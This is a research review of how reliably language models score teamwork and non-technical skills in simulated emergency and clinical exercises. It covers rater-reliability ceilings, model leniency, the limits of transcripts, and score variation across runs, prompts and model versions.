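Unreliable human ratings limit how well any model can appear to do. Suppose each score from a human rater is the team's true score plus a random error, and the errors vary as much as the true scores do. Half the variation in the ratings is then real, so their reliability is 0.50. A perfect model would give every team its true score, yet its correlation with this rater would be only about 0.71, because of the rater's errors. The general formula, known as the attenuation formula, is

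highest expected correlation = √(reliability of human ratings × reliability of model scores).

A perfect model's scores would have a reliability of 1, so the ceiling would be √0.50, or 0.71. If their reliability were 0.80, the ceiling would fall to √(0.50 × 0.80), or 0.63.

Averaging the ratings of several people raises the ceiling on how strongly a model's scores can correlate with them. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* similar raters has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For three raters with a reliability of 0.50 each, the average has a reliability of 0.75, which raises the ceiling to √0.75, or about 0.87.

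The table applies the formula to the medical studies, assuming a perfect model.

| Human ratings | Reliability of one rater | Ceiling with one rater | Ceiling with the average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANTS total (Zwaan and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| ANTS "exchanging information" (Zwaan and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| TEAM total (Marynen and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
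| Mayo scale (Soghikian and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| TPOT (Soghikian and colleagues) | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Clinical Teamwork Scale (Soghikian and colleagues) | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

A correlation of 0.45 with one rater would therefore be a poor result on the ANTS total but close to the ceiling on "exchanging information". These ceilings are rough estimates. The ICCs include differences in raters' strictness as error, but correlations are unaffected by them, so the true ceilings are probably a little higher. The samples are also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the ANTS total implies a ceiling with one rater anywhere from 0.38 to 0.86.

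The formula also shows when error in the human ratings explains little of a model's low correlation with them. Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling for a perfect model estimates what the correlation would be if the ratings had no error. If a model's correlation with the average of three raters is 0.30 and the ceiling is 0.87, the corrected correlation is only about 0.34.

This correction assumes that the raters make independent errors. If they all overrate teams that sound confident, the formula treats their shared bias as part of the true score. A model with the same bias would then look more accurate than it is.

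### What a sound comparison needs

A study that tests a model should have several people rate every team independently, without seeing the model's scores. It should report the raters' reliability for each skill as well as for the total score, since reliability can be acceptable for the total even when the raters hardly agree on one of the skills. The sample should include some weak teams, and not all of them should be obvious failures staged by actors.

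Researchers should also test the model in the same way as each human rater. They can leave out one rater, average the others' scores, and compare both the model and the omitted rater with that average, repeating this for every rater, much as the SOPHIE 2.0 study did for conversations with patients. With four raters who each have a reliability of 0.50, the omitted rater's expected correlation with the average of the other three is √(0.50 × 0.75), or 0.61, while a perfect model would reach 0.87. A model that scores 0.61 is about as good as one more human rater, which may be enough for practice but is far from perfect.

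A model and human raters may disagree partly because they received different material. If the raters watched a video and the model read a transcript, some of the raters should also score the transcript alone. Otherwise, a low correlation could mean either that the model judged badly or that the transcript didn't contain enough information to judge the teamwork.

Even when experts on a panel agree on one score, another panel can reach a different one. For the NOTECHS test, three training captains from British Airways and five from Lufthansa formed separate panels and discussed each video until they reached a consensus. The two panels differed on 46% of the category ratings, though only 6% of the ratings fell on opposite sides of the line between "poor" and "acceptable". They agreed on 81% of the pass-or-fail decisions. O'Connor and colleagues attribute some of the differences to the airlines'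 operating procedures, so a model that meets one airline's standard could fail to meet the other's.

Where the panels disagreed, the researchers used the skill level written into the actors' script as the standard. This standard doesn't depend on the raters, but it is valid only if the actors showed that level. In one video, a captain gives an unfamiliar first officer little or no support, and the panels disagreed about whether the captain should pass. Most of the 105 instructors then disagreed with the answer based on the script.

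Random errors in human ratings don't explain why a model would consistently score teams higher than people do. Such errors make some scores too high and others too low, so they largely cancel out over many teams. If a rater's errors on TEAM's 44-point total had a standard deviation of 3 points, the average error over 100 teams would typically be about 0.3 points, which is too small to explain a model scoring those teams 4 points higher on average.

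A model may look lenient because the human rater is strict. The two ANTS raters gave average totals of 42.0 and 45.4 on a scale from 15 to 60, although they had trained together. A model that matched the second rater would have looked lenient compared with the first alone. With several raters, researchers can check whether the model scores higher than all of them. If it does, a school that uses the model's scores with a pass mark based on those raters' standard will pass people they would have failed, even if the raters' individual scores are noisy.

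## How model scores compare with instructors' ratings of teams

Few researchers have compared a model's scores with instructors' scores for the same teams. Hasan and colleagues found good agreement on conversations between a clinician and a patient, but agreement on teams has mostly been much weaker. In the study closest to real emergency training, the model's scores had almost no relation to the instructors' scores in four of five areas.

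### Paramedic students at a football stadium

*AI-Based Assessment of Non-Technical Skills in Prehospital Simulations* (Mitsuhashi, Akiba and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 32 pairs of first-year paramedic students in Japan. Each pair had five minutes to help a spectator at a football stadium who had chest pain, breathlessness or dizziness, while another person played the patient's friend or relative. Three paramedic instructors gave each pair a score of 1, 3 or 5 in each of five areas. GPT-4o applied the same rubric to a transcript that listed each utterance with its speaker, start time and end time.

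The researchers decided in advance that an AC2 of at least 0.60 would count as substantial agreement. No area reached it.

| Area | Model's median | Instructors' median | Average difference | AC2 | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and interpersonal manner | 5 | 3 | +1.4 | −0.152 | −0.038 |
| Order and completeness of information gathering | 3 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.194 | 0.409 |
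| Detail of follow-up questions | 3 | 3 | +0.1 | 0.297 | −0.136 |
| Actions suited to the situation | 5 | 3 | +1.6 | −0.153 | 0.008 |
| Time management | 5 | 3 | +1.3 | 0.091 | −0.011 |

The model's scores were 1.3 to 1.6 points higher than the instructors' in three areas. One level on this scale is two points, so the average difference would be 1.4 if the model scored seven pairs in ten one level too high and matched the instructors on the rest. Mitsuhashi and colleagues call these figures median differences, but they equal the rounded averages from the paper's Bayesian analysis. A median of 1.4 is also impossible if the model and the instructors gave only scores of 5, 3 or 1.

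The AC2 values look too low for the quadratic weighting that the paper describes. On a three-level scale, quadratic weights give a one-level gap 0.75 of the credit for an exact match. If the model gave every pair a 5 and the instructors gave every pair a 3, the chance term would be 0.50, so AC2 would be (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.50. Without weights, the same scores would give −0.33. The published values for communication and actions are negative, so the calculation may have left out the weights. If it did, the correct values would be higher, and some might come near the target of 0.60. Those higher values would still be little evidence that the model scores well, because in this example it gets 0.50 by giving every pair the same score.

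Kappa is more informative here, and it is close to zero or negative in four areas. Leniency alone would lower kappa but not reduce it to zero, as long as the model still gave its higher scores to the pairs the instructors preferred. The scores also varied little. For communication, at least three quarters of the model's scores were 5, and the middle half of the instructors' scores were all 3.

The exception is the order and completeness of information gathering, where kappa was 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.61). The instructors used the whole scale on this item, and a transcript contains most of what a rater needs. It shows whether the students asked about allergies, medicines, medical history and the patient's last meal, and in what order.

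The paper doesn't report how well the three instructors agreed, or how the researchers combined their three scores into one. Without this information, nobody can estimate how closely even a perfect model could have agreed with the instructors. If all three instructors were strict, that might explain some of the model's apparent leniency. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that instructors who saw a clinical mistake may have given the pair lower scores in other areas too (a halo effect).

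They contrast this with the model, which they say scored each area independently. But a single prompt asked for all five scores in one table, after the model had sorted every utterance into a category. The model had its earlier scores in context when it wrote each later one, so its scores could also have shown a halo effect. Separate prompts for each area, like those Huynh and colleagues used for interviews, would have come closer to independent scoring.

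A more basic problem with the communication score is that the rubric requires evidence a transcript doesn't contain. It gives a 5 when tone of voice, eye contact, facial expression and general demeanour are appropriate and reassuring. The prompt told the model to apply the criteria exactly as written and to rely only on the conversation data, but it could not do both because a transcript doesn't record eye contact. GPT-4o's median score for communication was still 5. The rubric had no "cannot tell" option, whereas Globerson and colleagues let human raters in the Vantage study answer "NA" if a conversation held too little evidence.

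The students spoke Japanese, which expresses courtesy through honorific forms and set phrases, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues think GPT-4o may have given these too much weight. First-year students in a programme that stresses formal politeness could use the right phrases even while looking at their equipment.

### Emails from cyber-incident teams

Švábenský and colleagues tested a newer model, but on emails rather than speech. Their 23 teams, made up almost entirely of students, each did a 90-minute exercise on either data-stealing malware or phishing. The teams had to answer messages from people in a fictional organisation, such as someone whose computer stopped working after they opened an attachment.

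Two instructors scored each team's emails on three criteria: whether they were concise and well organised, whether they suited the reader, and whether the English was correct. They gave 2 points for "yes", 1 for "partially" and 0 for "no", then discussed their differences and settled on a final score. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 applied the same criteria. The table shows each model's root mean square error against the final scores, where 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the largest possible error.

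| Model | Malware exercise (13 teams) | Phishing exercise (10 teams) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Before their discussion, the instructors' error against each other was 0.32. They differed on 10% of the scores, never by more than one point.

GPT-4o's result is worse than it may look. A program that always answered "partially" would have an error of at most 1.00, because it could never be more than one point off. For one team, whose emails included the line "!Check your email password and what you have sent!!!!!!!!!", GPT-4o and the instructors gave scores at opposite ends of the scale on all three criteria.

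GPT-5.2 reduced the error by about a third, but its error was still more than twice the instructors'. GPT-5.2 may not have been much better than the program that always answers "partially", which would do at least as well if half of the instructors' scores were 1. The paper doesn't report how the instructors' scores were distributed or whether the models tended to score too high or too low.

The researchers also used a model to identify the emotional tone of the emails. It found almost nothing but anxiety, probably because the messages were full of phrases like "cyber attack" and "data loss". A model that responds to such phrases this way would be poor at judging how calm an emergency team was, since such teams also have to talk about alarming things.

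Švábenský and colleagues conclude that a human instructor has to review a language model's output. Their results are limited evidence about teamwork, because one member could have written all of a team's emails. The results do show that a model can disagree with instructors even when it has all the text they scored. However, the instructors knew the exercise well, which may have helped them judge whether a reply suited its reader.

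### Discussion groups, flight crews and artillery

The main exception to these poor results is the study by Xie and colleagues, in which GPT-4.1 rated ten small-group discussions about as consistently as education researchers did. On several aspects of collaboration, the model also ranked the groups in roughly the same order as the average human rating. Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders, was 0.77 for handling conflict, 0.76 for communication and 0.71 for emotional climate. It was only 0.26 for context (who was collaborating, where and why), but the human raters hardly agreed with each other on that either.

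Xie and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4.1 gave the same reasons as people. Claude Sonnet 4 compared pairs of written analyses and rated from 1 to 5 how far they described the same behaviour and reached similar conclusions. Pairs of human analyses averaged 3.50, and pairs of one human and one GPT-4.1 analysis averaged 3.43. On communication, however, the averages were 3.63 and 3.00, a significant difference. GPT-4.1 ranked the groups' communication much as people did, but partly for different reasons. These figures are rough because they come from only ten discussions.

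The groups were children in workshops and students in classes, discussing subjects such as policy or generative AI. Their work in these discussions was mostly talking. The raters and the model also used the same transcripts, which removes one major source of disagreement.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a language model's scores with instructors' ratings for flight crews, although the aviation industry has rated crews for decades. The closest system is *ASTRA*, which scores the radio calls of individual air-traffic controllers.

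The military evidence is also indirect. Salisbury and Huberdeau (2025), in *Large Language Models for Automated Grading and Synthetic Data Generation*, tested GPT-4o on calls for artillery fire, in which a forward observer radios a target's position and corrects the aim. GPT-4o wrote 45 transcripts with observers of high, medium or low skill and scored them on six items. It gave the more skilled observers higher scores, as intended. But no person scored the transcripts, and the test is circular, because a model that writes hesitation into a beginner's lines will probably also mark down hesitation when scoring.

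The study contains another case of a model scoring something it could not observe. One of the six items is how promptly the observer replies. The example transcript in the paper has no times, yet GPT-4o gave a weak observer 4 out of 5 for timing and explained that the replies were "mostly prompt".

### What the words leave out

In the invented gallbladder operation, the nurse says, "Suction's on. Do you want the open set ready?" The transcript would be the same if the nurse had said this calmly, impatiently or too quietly for the surgeon to hear. The transcript also doesn't show whether the nurse looked up first to check that the surgeon could take in a question.

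A transcript records what people say about their actions, which may be wrong. It doesn't show whether the suction was on, for example. A paramedic student who says "I'm checking the pulse" with two fingers in the wrong place produces the same line in the transcript as one who does it properly. A student who finds the pulse without speaking produces no line. An instructor in the room can distinguish all three cases.

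Silence is especially misleading in practised teams, where people know each other's work well enough to act without being asked. An experienced nurse might have opened the instruments for open surgery as soon as the surgeon mentioned the bleeding, without asking the question in line 2. That nurse would have done more to prepare, but the transcript would lack its best evidence that the nurse was thinking ahead. A model that scores teamwork by spoken offers of help would give the better nurse a lower score.

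Psychologists call the common understanding behind such coordination a shared mental model. Mitsuhashi and colleagues warn that transcript scoring may undervalue concise communication under pressure and overrate exchanges that are polite but clinically weak. Their results fit the warning about overrating, but they can't show whether concise communication is undervalued, because first-year students in a five-minute exercise are not a practised team. Testing that would require experienced teams that perform well and say little.

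The virtual operating room built by Barker and colleagues records more than speech. It tracks heads and hands so that people can nod and point. It doesn't capture facial expressions or fine finger movements, because the researchers wanted it to run on ordinary consumer headsets. They acknowledge that the model may therefore miss some signs of emotion and leadership.

Researchers can find out how much a change of medium affects ratings by asking people to rate the same performance in both media. In *Utilising Video Recordings to Assess Student Pilot Performance*, Moncion, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared grades given live during a simulated flight with grades given from video. Agreement was moderate to substantial, but 19.6% of the grades changed by a major amount, some of them to or from the failing mark. The video may have hidden something, or the graders may have been inconsistent. Even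 a recording with pictures and sound can't be assumed to produce the same grade as live observation.

A doctoral dissertation completed in Nebraska in 2025 compared scoring from video with scoring from transcripts, using 32 practice teaching sessions by 16 medical trainees. Human raters scored the sessions both ways, and an AI system scored only the transcripts. All used the same three-point rubric for skills such as decision making, leading and teamwork. The human scores from video and from transcripts did not differ significantly on any element, in any category or overall. The AI system gave significantly higher scores than the human raters on some elements in each of the five categories, and its scores varied less.

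This suggests that the transcripts held enough information for a person to score the sessions, and that the AI system was lenient for some other reason. But the dissertation used sign tests, which count how often one score is higher than the other and ignore ties, and a three-point scale produces many ties. The tests could easily have missed a real difference between video and transcript scores, although the same kind of test did detect the AI system's leniency. Teaching also depends mainly on speech, so the result may not apply to a team moving a patient or stopping a bleed.

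### Missing information or missing understanding

Mitsuhashi and colleagues explain GPT-4o's scores by the "symbol grounding problem", the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's 1990 term for the problem of how symbols get their meaning. A person learns what "thank you" means partly from faces, voices and situations in which people are grateful, whereas a language model learns it mainly from the words around it. On this view, GPT-4o could recognise the form of a reassuring sentence without knowing what reassurance is, while the instructors judged whether the patient was reassured.

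A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o never saw or heard the students. Even an experienced paramedic who understands reassurance well could not have judged eye contact from the transcript alone.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues propose a test: if their explanation is right, models should disagree with people most in areas that depend on emotion and context, and less once they receive sound and video. But the simpler explanation also predicts both results. To tell the two explanations apart, people have to score the same transcripts as the model.

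The Nebraska dissertation made this comparison and found that people did better. The cyber exercises also suggest that missing information doesn't explain the failures, at least for GPT-4o. Symbol grounding isn't necessarily the explanation either, because a model can fail for many other reasons, such as a poor prompt or a different standard for full marks.

Some results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a lack of symbol grounding is the main obstacle, because empathy and emotional climate should then be among the aspects models score worst. Hasan and colleagues' model, working from transcripts, agreed with human raters better on empathy than on whether a clinician gave the news clearly. In Xie and colleagues' study, emotional climate was among the aspects on which the model came closest to the human ranking.

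The wording of the paramedic rubric may also explain why GPT-4o was lenient in three areas. In those areas, a 5 differs from a 3 largely by the absence of faults. For communication, a 3 means "some instability or minor issues", and for time management it means that parts of the work were inefficient. Such faults often leave no trace in a transcript, so a model that finds none and takes the rubric literally will give a 5. To get a 5 for information gathering, however, the students had to cover all the necessary questions, and a transcript shows when one is missing. GPT-4o's scores in that area were half a point lower than the instructors' on average.

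Under this explanation, the model lacks information it needs and wrongly treats the absence of visible faults as evidence of good performance. Researchers could easily test this by adding a "cannot tell" option to the rubric and rescoring the same transcripts.

### Adding pictures and sound

If models were lenient only because they lacked information, a model that could see and hear the team should no longer be lenient. In *Multimodal artificial intelligence assessment of simulated cardiac arrest performance*, Dion, Cardenas-Mancera and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro video with sound of six simulated cardiac arrests, each about ten minutes long and acted by doctors from a script. In two of them, everything went well. In another two, the team departed from resuscitation guidelines, and in the last two, the non-technical skills were poor.

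Two experienced instructors watched the same videos and marked on a checklist whether the team leader had taken each of 12 or 16 actions, such as assigning roles or giving the right drug. They then settled disagreements by discussion. The model completed the same checklist six times for each video, which produced 504 ratings.

Gemini recognised 98% of the actions that the leader had carried out, but it gave credit for 42% of those the leader had omitted or done wrongly (66 of 156 ratings). Its kappa was 0.62 with the instructors' agreed answers, and 0.53 and 0.59 with the individual instructors. The instructors' kappa with each other was 0.78.

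The model was therefore still lenient when it could see and hear the team. The pattern of errors also differs from what symbol grounding would predict. Agreement was highest in the scenarios with poor non-technical skills (kappa 0.73) and lowest in those with breaches of the guidelines (0.42). The model noticed the leader's failure to assign roles in every run of the two scenarios where this happened, and it noticed poor team communication in eight of 12 runs. It did worst on timing and order. For example, when the leader was late in giving an electric shock, the model marked this as a fault in only two of six runs.

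Sometimes the model mentioned the delay in its written reasoning but still gave credit. In those cases, it applied a looser standard than the instructors did. Dion and colleagues suggest that it may have read the checklist more literally than the instructors, since the leader did deliver the shock. They recommend stating time limits in the checklist, with a number of seconds instead of "immediately".

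The model also rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Nearly half of the 66 undeserved credits had a confidence of 100, so an instructor who checked only low-confidence answers would have missed many of them.

The videos came from a single fixed camera with built-in microphones, so some speech may have been unclear. The study covers only the leader's actions, and most of the checklist concerns medical treatment. But Dion and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar result, in which models that scored videos of clinical examinations usually gave higher marks than human examiners and agreed with them less on steps that required listening.

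Park, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Complementary Error Patterns Between Human Evaluators and GPT-4o*, also used video, with 110 recordings of members of the public performing CPR. They describe the human and model errors as complementary, which is a reason to use a model as a second rater, because it may catch what the first rater misses. However, each recording shows an individual's skill, not a team's.

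Newer models may be much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o at following events in a video. Nobody appears to have published a test of a model from the second half of 2026 rating a whole team, or of any language model scoring a whole emergency team on behavioural markers from video and sound.

### Can a school correct for leniency?

The models in these studies often score more leniently than people, but not always. Xie and colleagues' model gave an average of 68 out of 100 across the seven aspects, and the human raters gave 67. Its scores were higher than theirs on four aspects and lower on three. Cheng and colleagues' model gave debriefings lower scores than people did.

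The small models tested by Obuseh and colleagues also scored harshly. Human raters marked 115 of the 701 test exchanges as less than exemplary. Judging by the published precision and recall, Llama 3.1 marked down about 190 and Mistral about 160. The examples given to the models may be the reason. The researchers describe choosing one strong and one weak example for each of the four NOTSS categories, so half of the examples were weak, compared with about one in six of the real exchanges. This could have led the models to give too many low ratings, which would fit Huynh and colleagues' finding that using only strong examples made a model more lenient.

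A model's severity therefore seems to depend partly on choices a school controls, such as the examples and the wording of each level. A school could have several instructors score a sample of its own teams, compare their average with the model's, and adjust the prompt or the scores. It would have to repeat this whenever it changed the model or the rubric.

Subtracting a fixed amount from every score corrects the average but not the ranking. If Mitsuhashi and colleagues had subtracted 1.4 points from every communication score, GPT-4o would have matched the instructors on average. But at least three quarters of the pairs would still have had the same score, 3.6, so an instructor could not have used it to tell which of those pairs had communicated well.

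## Whether the same performance gets the same score twice

Correcting a model for leniency works only if its scores don't shift afterwards. The same recorded performance can get a different score for four reasons. The model chooses its words partly at random, so a second run may give a different score. Someone may reword the prompt or list the criteria in another order. The school or its supplier may switch to a new version of the model. The speech recogniser may also produce a different transcript of the same recording.

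Repeated runs on one transcript with the same model and prompt test only whether scores vary between runs. Garces and colleagues got identical labels from repeated runs, and Takahashi and colleagues found that models scored interviews consistently, but neither result shows whether scores would change after a model update or a reworded prompt.

### Temperature and rounding

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. Suppose it is about to write the surgeon's score for exchanging information, and gives "3" a probability of 60% and "2" a probability of 40%. At a temperature of 1, the software picks according to these probabilities, so about four runs in ten produce a 2. At any other temperature *T* above 0, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales them so they add up to 100%. With *T*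 = 0.5, the chances become 69% and 31%. At a temperature of 0, it always picks "3".

Even at temperature 0, two runs can differ because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The order of addition therefore affects the result. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes this as a frequent cause of variation at temperature 0, citing work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random choices, doesn't prevent it.

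When two tokens are almost equally likely, these tiny differences can change which one the model picks, and one different word early in its reasoning can lead to a different score. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the variation is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so borderline scores should be the most likely to change. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that some serving systems have begun to adopt software that avoids the batch problem.

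In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had seven models rate summaries and chatbot answers twice, using the same prompt at temperature 0. The models repeated their exact score in 64% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the task. For GPT-5.4, the range was 73% to 89%.

*LUDIUS* (2026), a test of how robots behave around people, reports more consistent results. A model rescored 273 recorded episodes and reached the original outcome every time. Each outcome was a pass or a fail, which changes less easily than a score from 1 to 10.

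Scoring at temperature 0 can also lose information. If one team has a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 2, and another has chances of 95% and 5%, both get a 3 at temperature 0. The average of many runs at temperature 1 would be about 2.6 for the first team and 2.95 for the second. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) saw this effect in one of six models that rated short stories. As they raised the temperature and averaged ten ratings per story, the correlation between that model's ratings and human ratings rose from 0.22 to 0.31.

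### Four models and 18 counselling sessions

In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) compared repeated model scores with expert ratings, though for counselling, not teamwork. They used 18 written conversations in Japanese between an AI counsellor and an AI client. The counsellor was GPT-4-turbo with a one-line instruction in six conversations, GPT-4-turbo following a detailed procedure in another six, and Claude 3 Opus following the same procedure in the last six.

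Fifteen counselling experts rated the sessions from 1 to 5 on five scales, with eight to ten experts per session. Four of the scales come from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. A good counsellor encourages "change talk", which is what clients say in favour of changing, and softens "sustain talk", which is what they say in favour of staying as they are.

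In mid-2026, four models scored every session three times on each scale, with a separate prompt for each scale. The table gives each model's ICC for a single run, with differences between runs counted as error. The last column gives the average distance between the model's scores and the experts' mean rating, in points.

| Model | Change talk | Sustain talk | Partnership | Empathy | Overall quality | Distance from experts |
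|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 1.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Fable 5 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

GPT-5.5 was the most consistent model, averaging 0.81 over the five scales against 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.8, but its scores were much further from the experts' than Claude's were. All four models gave higher scores than the experts for overall quality, by 1.17 to 1.93 points, and for softening sustain talk, by 0.93 to 1.50 points. Claude Opus 4.8 almost matched the experts' average on change talk and partnership.

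Besides the leniency, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 gave higher scores to the sessions that the experts thought worse. For overall quality, the experts gave GPT-4-turbo an average of 2.39 with the one-line instruction and 3.22 with the detailed procedure, while Fable 5 gave it 4.44 and 3.97. Fable 5's scores were fairly consistent, with an ICC of 0.81.

Kiuchi and colleagues found that the models' explanations often included praise for respectful wording, orderly structure and quick planning in sessions where the experts found emotional depth lacking. The researchers also compared low and maximum reasoning settings for three of the models. At the maximum, the models' scores were about as far from the experts' scores as at the low setting, or slightly farther.

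The low ICCs for sustain talk exaggerate how inconsistent the scores were. Claude Opus 4.8 gave nearly every session about a 4 on that scale, so even small changes between runs made up most of the variation. The published averages and standard deviations imply that its scores typically varied by about 0.24 points from run to run, compared with about 0.32 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash on partnership, where the ICC was 0.95. A school with a fixed pass mark should therefore look at the variation in points as well as the ICC.

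The experts' scores are also an imperfect standard. The ICC for a single expert was 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the scales and only 0.03 on softening sustain talk. The simulated clients rarely resisted, so the counsellors had little sustain talk to soften. The conversations were typed exchanges between two speakers, which gave the models a complete and accurate record. Scores for a real team would vary for additional reasons.

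### Rewording and reordering the prompt

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistent current models are in general. The test has 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right on every attempt at every version. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, so models are probably more consistent on ordinary questions. But each of these questions has one right answer, unlike a rating of leadership.

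When a model has to interpret a rubric, a small change in the prompt's wording can change its scores more than rerunning the same prompt does. In *LLM-Based Data Generation and Clinical Skills Evaluation for Low-Resource French OSCEs* (Huang, Bourgeade and Illina, 2026), GPT-4o completed checklists for invented conversations between medical students and patients. Repeated runs with the same prompt agreed at a kappa of about 0.9. When the researchers changed only the instruction, from "strictly evaluate" to a more relaxed phrase, kappa between the two versions fell to 0.66.

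In one of their examples, a student asks, "Do you smoke?" and the patient answers, "I smoke ten cigarettes a day." Under a relaxed standard, the student passes the item on smoking frequency because the information came up, but under a strict one the student has to ask about frequency or acknowledge the answer. Neither reading is a random error, so a school has to decide which one it wants and write that into the rubric. The same choice arises in the invented gallbladder operation, where the surgeon reports the blood loss only because the anaesthetist asks.

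Changes that should make no difference also affect scores. Xu and colleagues asked six models to rate stories and summaries on several criteria in one prompt, and changed only the order of the criteria. The order significantly affected scores in 58 of 60 combinations of model and criterion. The gap between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model and the texts, and the largest gap was 0.80. A NOTSS prompt that asks for all 12 elements at once could have the same problem.

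The order of the score levels also affects the score. Xu and colleagues rotated the five levels so that each appeared equally often in each position, so an unbiased model would pick each position 20% of the time. With summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. Other models were biased toward the first position. Telling the models to ignore the order made almost no difference, but adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

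Kim and colleagues reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant "poor", and converted the scores back afterwards. In 34 of 35 combinations of model and task, the converted scores agreed with the original scores less than identical runs agreed with each other. On summaries, agreement fell from 90% to 65% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 86% to 82% for GPT-5.4.

These experiments used written texts, and most of the models were small or have since been superseded. Nobody appears to have published similar tests with team transcripts.

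### A new model or a new transcript

A new model version can change scores more than a new prompt. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), two versions of Claude Opus reviewed about two dozen research papers. When asked to give an accepting score to roughly the top 30%, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Several changes to the prompt and the surrounding software moved no model's acceptance rate by more than 25 percentage points, while the gap between the two Opus versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

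*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found a smaller effect. Upgrading to a newer model in the same family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, which would be about 0.4 points on the 1-to-4 NOTSS scale.

A new model version can also give most performances the same score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 to score research proposals. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top group changed.

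Schools may not know that a version has changed, because providers may put a new version behind the same model name without announcing it (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026).

The transcript is the fourth source of change, and studies of team scoring appear not to have measured its effect separately. An updated speech recogniser or a different noise filter could turn the surgeon's "I can't see where it's coming from" into "I can see", which would justify a different score for the decision to wait. Researchers could measure the effect by transcribing each recording with several recognisers and scoring every transcript with the same model and prompt.

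### A team just above the pass mark

Suppose a team's scores for the same performance, over a very large number of runs, are normally distributed with an average of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A pass mark of 3.0 is half a standard deviation below that average, so the team fails on about 31% of runs.

If the runs are independent, the average of *n* runs has a standard deviation of 0.4 / √*n*. With five runs, this is 0.18, and the chance of failing falls to about 13%.

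| Runs averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Chance that the team fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.13 | 6% |
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.6% |

Averaging is an improvement only if the team deserves to pass. Suppose a panel of experts would have given the team 2.8, and the model scores it 0.4 points too high on average. The expected score is still 3.2 and the table stays the same, but the team should now fail. A single run correctly fails it 31% of the time, while the average of 25 runs almost never does, because averaging reduces the random variation between runs but not the 0.4-point bias.

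When five instructors' scores are averaged, a strict instructor can partly offset a lenient one. Five runs of one model with one prompt share the same tendency towards strict or lenient scores, as well as any errors in the transcript. If differences between transcripts of the recording added variation to the score with a standard deviation of 0.3, the team would fail 34% of the time on a single run, and 28% of the time even if five runs on one transcript were averaged.

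Human examiners are inconsistent too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research finding that examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results in the clinical examinations for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians. That figure covers all candidates, including many far from the pass mark, so it isn't comparable with the 31% for one borderline team.

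### Checks a training programme can run

A programme can start by scoring a sample of transcripts several times with nothing changed. This gives the standard deviation of each skill's score and shows how many runs a stable average needs. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which uses models to grade attempts at research problems, has two models each grade 52 submissions four times and reports how often all four runs agree on the overall grade, on each pass decision and on each rubric item. This design is useful because the scores for individual skills, which a debriefing depends on, can change while the overall score stays the same.

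The programme can also vary the order of the criteria and score levels between runs. For the models that benefited in the study by Xu and colleagues, three different orders of the score levels gave about two thirds of the improvement from ten. Repeating one fixed order ten times gave only 8% of that improvement. Prompting separately for each skill avoids the problem of criterion order, and in *LLM Judges as Raters* it also halved the halo effect.

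During a course or an examination period, the programme should keep the same model version, prompt, settings and speech recogniser, and record all of them with each score. A model on the programme's own computers can't change without the programme knowing. With a hosted model, the programme can request a dated version, but the provider may withdraw it, as happened to the essay researchers in the middle of their study.

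The programme therefore needs a fixed set of reference transcripts, including some from weak and borderline teams, that several instructors have already scored. It should have the model rescore them after every change, and also on a regular schedule in case there are unannounced changes. It also has to keep the recordings and transcribe them again to test the speech recogniser.

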